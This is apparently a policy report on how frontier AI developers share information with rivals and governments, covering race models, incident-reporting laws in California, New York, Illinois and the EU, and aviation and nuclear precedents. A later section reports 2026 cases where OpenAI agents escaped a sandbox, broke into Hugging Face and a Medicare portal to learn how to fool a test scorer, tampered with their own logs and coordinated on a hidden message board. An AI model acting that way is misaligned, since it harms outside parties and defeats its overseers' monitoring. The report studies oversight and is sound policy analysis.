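Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can keep a new capability secret until they deploy it. The longer it stays secret, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. By this reasoning, rivals should know about one another's internal models, which is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's advice.

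The models reach different conclusions because developers use information differently in each. Armstrong's teams use it to decide how recklessly to compete in a single contest, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to check whether a rival is still holding back. The newer model better fits companies that release several models a year, but it assumes that safety progress comes from outside the firms, so they cannot speed up by skimping on it. Even with full transparency, its firms may race when risk is intermediate.

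A state could also share information in return for a rival's agreement to limit its AI development. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) studies a deal between two states in which the leader keeps sharing its less advanced discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful form of AI. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The deal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

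Paying the laggard to stop racing would not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. A laggard that received one large payment could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

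The bargain often works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader is confident enough to stop sharing. If everyday AI advances are valuable enough, the bargain fails whatever the gap, because both sides would rather race.

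This kind of sharing demands much more than a safety report, since the leader hands over useful technology. It is also hard to extend to several companies, because any of them might use another's concessions to catch up. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. An information policy that works for two competitors may therefore fail when there are more.

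### What people do in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested such pressures with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Pairs of participants played rival companies and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in each round. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

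The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front won 100 units, but risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings from the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

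The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was no longer significant when the researchers left participants' first-round choices out of the analysis. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, though it may well do so.

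The experiment also does not test secrecy, because every participant could see the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. Unlike an AI disaster, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The imitation result still gives some support to the idea of reassurance, because it suggests that visible caution can spread as well as visible recklessness. However, Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their analysis does not isolate cause and effect.

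### What companies share, and with whom

The race models mainly deal with information about capabilities, but companies hold other kinds too. They differ in how useful they are to outsiders and how dangerous it would be for competitors to have them.

| Information | Main value of sharing it | Main danger if rivals learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Defenders can prepare | A close competitor may cut safety |
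| Safety methods | Other developers can copy them | Some also improve the product |
| Incidents and flaws | Others can avoid or repair them | Leaks may reach attackers before the repair |
| Plans | Testers and agencies can get ready | Competitors may hurry to release first |

The strongest case is for sharing safety methods with rivals. A safeguard that slows development less lets a company be equally safe while losing less speed, which weakens the motive to cut corners. Armstrong's model leaves this out because it holds fixed how much speed a company must give up for a given level of safety. Stafford and Trager include a related benefit, which is that a laggard runs no risk of accidents with technology the leader has already tested. Incident reports can be nearly as safe to share if they describe what went wrong without revealing how the model was built.

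It is harder to judge whether sharing plans makes AI development safer. Belfield concedes that competitors might change their own schedules to beat an announced date, but also thinks that schools, job centres and others outside government would benefit from public notice. The paper says that these drawbacks and benefits must be weighed, but not which are greater. For information about security, it proposes a more definite compromise, in which a company says publicly whether its protection is adequate but tells only trusted bodies, such as its home government, which RAND level it has reached.

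A confidential report to a government avoids the main danger in Armstrong's model, because rivals learn nothing from it. The government can still use it to warn defenders and write better rules. But if reports are confidential, firms don't get the reassurance they need in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An agency could provide some of that reassurance by announcing that no company had crossed an agreed danger threshold, without saying which was closest.

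Outside bodies must keep the information they receive confidential, and companies worry that they will leak it. A government may also be in a race of its own. Officials who learn that a domestic company is only just ahead of a foreign one might press it to go faster, and the government would then be acting like a team in the model. Better information about the foreign side could instead reduce the pressure to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

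## What must developers tell governments now, and what do they share by choice?

The law now requires some confidential reports to governments. As of December 2026, California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents involving their most capable models, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and developers still mostly decide what to tell the federal government and one another.

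### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

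The law centers on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

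A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

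The condition about death or injury leaves a large gap. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 does not require the developer to report it. A warning would be most useful then, because defenders would still have time to prepare. If the thieves later use the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. Other law, such as investor disclosure rules for listed companies, might require the company to disclose the theft sooner.

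The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also seems to fall outside the definition because, according to the published account, nobody took the weights or was harmed. The same seems true of the incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests, unless a model also deceived Anthropic in the way the law describes.

Deception of the developer is the only item on the list that can trigger a report before anyone suffers harm. Even then, the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the paper's writers has since joined the state office that receives the reports,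 and another has joined Anthropic.

Theft of model weights should be rare and is fairly easy to define, so the Frontier Model Forum's worry about trivial reports is a poor reason to leave it out.

### Deadlines, secrecy and fines

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law does not require an analysis of the cause.

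Members of the public can file reports through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review what developers send but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, whether or not an incident has occurred. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They may prove more valuable than the incident reports because they can cover a model months before release, when outsiders know least about it.

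Developers have to summarise "any assessment" they make, so a company that tests little or poorly will have little useful information to report. SB 53 partly closes this loophole by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they assess the risk from internal use, and follow it. But each company writes its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues found that such frameworks are often vague.

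California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, it must also give the legislature and governor anonymised, combined information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, the public has no official way to learn whether companies have reported anything.

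Employees can report dangers that their company does not disclose. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to stop certain staff from warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Developers also may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must also share the disclosures at least quarterly with directors and officers, except those accused of wrongdoing in them, so in theory an employee's warning can reach the board even if the chief executive opposes it.

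When employees sue, part of the burden of proof also shifts to the company. If an employee shows that the warning probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, these protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, although much dangerous conduct in AI is legal.

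The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and trivial for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't. This gap could include a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before it earns $500 million a year.

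### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so theft of the weights without injury doesn't count as one in any of the three states. New York legislators rewrote the state's RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July. The European rules differ more, because they combine a general duty in the EU's AI Act with a voluntary code that supplies the details.

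| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Legal duty in force; code voluntary |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
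| Theft of weights that harms nobody | No report | No report | No report | Report within 5 days under the code |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must follow the AI Act's confidentiality rules |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

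All three states keep the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York and Illinois also start the ordinary reporting period earlier than California seems to. In those two states, it begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

Both states charge large developers for the cost of running the law, which should help agencies that receive reports but have nobody to read them. SB 53 has no such charge. New York's law is weaker in other respects. Davis Polk notes that it has no whistleblower protections, and its maximum fines are a tenth of what legislators first passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original limits as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for any after that.

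From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other states requires. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few candidates will qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers have rarely done formal audits.

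The Illinois law is the first in the US to require such audits. The audit covers the part of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but the duty to report incidents is in a different part. An auditor would probably still look at how a company identifies incidents, since the framework has to describe this. However, the law does not clearly require the auditor to look for incidents that the company failed to report, which seems a strange omission.

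In Europe, frontier developers fall mainly under Article 55 of the AI Act. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. That duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could impose fines from August 2026. Article 73 also covers serious incidents, but it concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, according to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

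The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns the vague phrase "undue delay" into deadlines. A signatory has two days to send a first report if its model was involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough.

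The code also asks for much more information than the American laws do. The company must describe the chain of events, the harm and its response. It must later add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, and any patterns that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A regulator could learn from these reports why something went wrong, which California's short form might not explain.

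The code expressly counts the removal of model weights from secure storage as a breach, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. For anyone worried about extreme risk, this is the most important difference from the state laws. But Latham & Watkins point out that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unsettled, which gives companies some room to decide what qualifies.

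Companies can decline to sign the code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Google and OpenAI agreed to it, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Meta must still obey the AI Act. Signing helps a company because the Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The possible fines are also large. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

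### How secure the state laws are

The state laws have drawn support from unexpected sources. OpenAI, which the laws regulate, endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI's support may also be a sign that the laws require little of it. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

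The main threat to state AI laws has come from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those that were more than "minimally burdensome". Six months later the White House had given no sign of suing a state over its AI law or withholding money from one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). Congress could override state laws more securely. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would block certain state laws on AI development for three years, but would also create national rules for frontier models.

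All three state laws let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal rule that the state recognises as at least roughly as strict, but no such rule exists yet. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

California may be the first to go further. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory outside oversight, minimum safety standards, an emergency power to shut down AI and a cap on AI systems improving themselves, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If adopted, these proposals would add powers to stop a company to a law about disclosure.

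### Testing by agreement

Federal officials learn about new models mostly by testing them with the developer's consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of this testing. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with all five major US developers and had carried out more than 40 evaluations.

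Testing can uncover a danger that the company has missed, which no reporting duty can do. It also happens before the harm that most of California's definition of a reportable incident requires. But it is unclear from the total of 40 evaluations how many models developers changed as a result, or how many were already public. CAISI cannot delay a release, and a company can limit what testers see, so the agreements work best when the developer wants to know about its model's faults.

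The executive order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up a wider review, which is also voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, according to Mondaq's article on Illinois. The order does not set a computing threshold, as the state laws do. This approach can keep up with the technology better than a fixed threshold, but developers may find it harder to know in advance whether a model will be covered. The order also provides for a cybersecurity clearinghouse to collect and pass on information.

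The terms of the companies' August 2026 agreement on testing before release were not public, so outsiders could not check how long the government would have for testing, what it would test, or what would happen after a bad result. There are good reasons to keep a model's weaknesses secret, but it is much harder to justify hiding the testing procedure, which outsiders need to know to tell whether a company has kept its word.

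### What rivals tell one another

Companies exchange information with competitors mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose March 2025 agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples of each. Flaws include jailbreaks and "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. Information about threats may identify a likely attacker or describe a method of gaining access. Dangerous capabilities include helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

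Only member firms take part, and the members do not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute gave several of those companies some of its lowest grades, so the scheme may leave out developers that most need to hear about a failed safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum announced plans in its February 2026 *Progress Update* to try voluntary sharing with other frontier companies.

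The same update reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

However, the FMF does not publish how many warnings its members exchanged, how quickly they did so, or whether recipients repaired anything. The update does not describe any individual cases either. The FMF could publish the number of warnings and the median time to a repair without giving attackers the details of unrepaired flaws. Without such figures, outsiders have only the FMF's word for its claim of success, and the FMF was created by its own members.

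Companies will probably also share some of the three categories more willingly than others. A company loses little by describing a jailbreak that works on many models. It has more to lose by reporting a new dangerous capability, because rivals would learn how far its research has progressed. The FMF should publish a separate total for each category, because a combined total would not show whether members were reporting many jailbreaks but few capabilities.

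### What governments tell companies

Governments have information that developers need, such as which foreign hacking groups are targeting AI companies and what methods they use. The state reporting laws do little to pass this on. California's law lists the bodies to which officials may forward an incident report, all of them parts of government. If one developer reports that a model deceived its monitors, a rival using the same monitoring method may hear nothing from Cal OES and would have to learn of it through the FMF or from the first company.

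Under testing agreements, companies get more information back from the government, including specific findings about their own products. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a known attack, the flaws could have let an intruder take control of systems the agent had access to. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

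Intelligence about attackers is harder to share because it may reveal how a government obtained it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires federal agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information with companies, including classified information for staff with security clearance. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical industries. In its February 2026 update, the FMF still listed new channels between industry and governments as something to establish "as needed".

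### Antitrust and the fear of being punished

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can infer an agreement from conduct, even without a written contract, and an exchange of business plans can be part of the evidence. The legal risk of a conversation between competitors therefore depends on its subject. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is fairly safe. Discussing release dates is riskier, and agreeing to hold back their next models is riskier still, because it deprives customers of products that competition would have given them.

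Unfortunately, these subjects also matter most for mutual restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh found harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress. Antitrust lawyers would probably be much more willing to let engineers discuss a broken safeguard than to let chief executives discuss a joint pause. The FMF's narrow categories fit this advice, and its update lists antitrust compliance as one purpose of its legal arrangements.

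Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Chatbot subscribers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

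An allegation is weak evidence about the law. The subscribers are also complaining about a slowdown, so a court could agree with them without casting doubt on the exchange of jailbreaks. Still, the case could make company lawyers cautious even about harmless conversations. Altman is right about the FMF's current categories, which companies already share without a waiver. Amodei has the better case if the talks are to cover joint limits on development. A waiver for that purpose would need firm boundaries, because companies could use "safety" as an excuse to delay products together and keep prices high.

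Companies also fear that governments will use what they share to punish them, and the state laws give them some reason to. In Illinois, incident reports go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for fines. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the state's attorney general. Neither California's law nor Illinois's bars officials from using a company's report against it. Exemption from public records laws keeps reports from journalists and competitors, but not from prosecutors.

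CAISI is not a regulator, which can make sharing information with it seem safer. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which decided in June 2026 which partners could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. No public evidence shows that voluntary test results influenced that decision, though a company deciding how much to show CAISI could reasonably wonder whether they did.

The 2015 cybersecurity law addressed both fears for ordinary hacking threats. It protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged threat information for cybersecurity purposes, and it largely barred governments from using what companies shared to take enforcement action against those companies' lawful activities. The law is well suited to sharing information about a stolen password or a new method of attack, but not evidence that a model can help design a biological virus. Its protections are also temporary,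 and Congress let them lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing them.

A similar rule for AI could protect prompt, honest reports while still allowing fines for concealment. It would have to protect the report without excusing the conduct it describes. Otherwise, a developer that had knowingly ignored a danger could escape punishment by being the first to report it.

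## Have reporting and sharing worked, in AI and in other industries?

California's law on reporting AI incidents had been in force for six months when OpenAI lost control of some of its models. Several similar cases became known over the following months, and together they are the first real test of reporting and sharing in AI. Aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity have a much longer history of reporting and sharing, but few studies of them include a proper comparison group.

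### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models ran on computers without normal internet access, as agents that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. They escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. About 700 agents took part, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

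Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. The FBI knew about it before OpenAI noticed anything, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert on 19 July.

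OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it missed earlier signs. In late May, one team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. An independent researcher later found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

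The Australian case went more slowly. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

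Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public and criticised OpenAI for the delay, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. Officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

The table adds two smaller cases, in which agents hijacked a disused German wiki and spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission.

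| Incident | Agents acted | OpenAI knew | OpenAI told the affected party | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs in late May | About 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| German wiki | May | Before September | No date published | Early September, from Reuters |
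| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | No date published | Mid-October, from OpenAI |

In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email, and in the meantime the portal's flaw remained open to anyone else who found it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to send the email. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period, because it runs from when a company discovers an incident. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring. If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did, and to California instead of Australia.

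### Why California's law did not apply

An official from the California office that receives incident reports told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the attack did neither. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running.

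That exclusion applies only to the part of the law about models deceiving their developers, and only if the developer designed the test to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and METR and Redwood found that agents had tampered with the logs of their own actions, so a regulator could argue that the incident was reportable after all. OpenAI could answer that the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, and that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. The state official gave his view 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings.

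A duty to report would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it identified its agents. It would matter more for companies that stay silent. KQED points out that nobody in government could say how often other developers had lost control of a model without disclosing it.

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the attack, the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. This would address the slow detection in the Medicare case. But the quoted text does not mention telling the third party,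 and it might not cover a disused wiki with nothing confidential on it.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

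The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists need not involve any harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Covering incidents without harm would remove the main obstacle to reporting a case like Hugging Face, though developers would still have to notice the incident.

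### What OpenAI chose to publish

In September OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend. Any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The company gives priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

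OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is much more useful than the short form that SB 53 requires. For example, the company found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It had used such monitors on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. It also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Other developers can use these findings to extend their monitoring to internal tests and to give agents a safe way to abandon a task that may be impossible.

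Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's first announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That announcement may have encouraged them to disclose, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The published cases are much less useful for judging how safe OpenAI is. The company warns that they do not show how often its models misbehave. Choosing cases that show new mechanisms suits researchers, but it could leave out repeats of known failures, which a regulator would want to hear about. In one of the October cases, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name.

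OpenAI also knew about the German wiki and said nothing until Reuters reported it. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged several other cases only after outsiders made them public.

The outside investigation had similar limits. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unusually generous access, including about 1,300 agent transcripts. But it limited the two groups to at most 18 days of activity, ending on 13 July, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why the company failed to act on the warnings from May.

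### Aviation and nuclear power

For 50 years, aviation has had a system for collecting safety warnings. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

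The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the reports in 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA about anything that seems unsafe. Analysts remove identifying details from the reports and send out warnings about hazards.

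The FAA promises not to use these reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Nobody has shown how many crashes this system prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but airlines also adopted ground-warning devices and better simulators. NASA itself cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how common a hazard is.

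The evidence is clearer that protecting people who report produces more reports. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003). The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase, and the increase does not prove that flying became safer.

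The American nuclear industry similarly failed to share a warning. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, though they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor wrote an internal warning, but it never reached the operators of Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company. In March 1979 those operators made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

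Nuclear companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. INPO also analyses incidents and shares the lessons. Poor grades embarrass chief executives in front of their peers and can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

Unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns in the US fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to fewer than one per plant a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to tell how much the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed, because every US nuclear operator had joined, leaving no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also tightened its own rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

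Peer pressure had limits too. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the regulator shut it down in 1987. INPO's reviewers also failed to prevent corrosion at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

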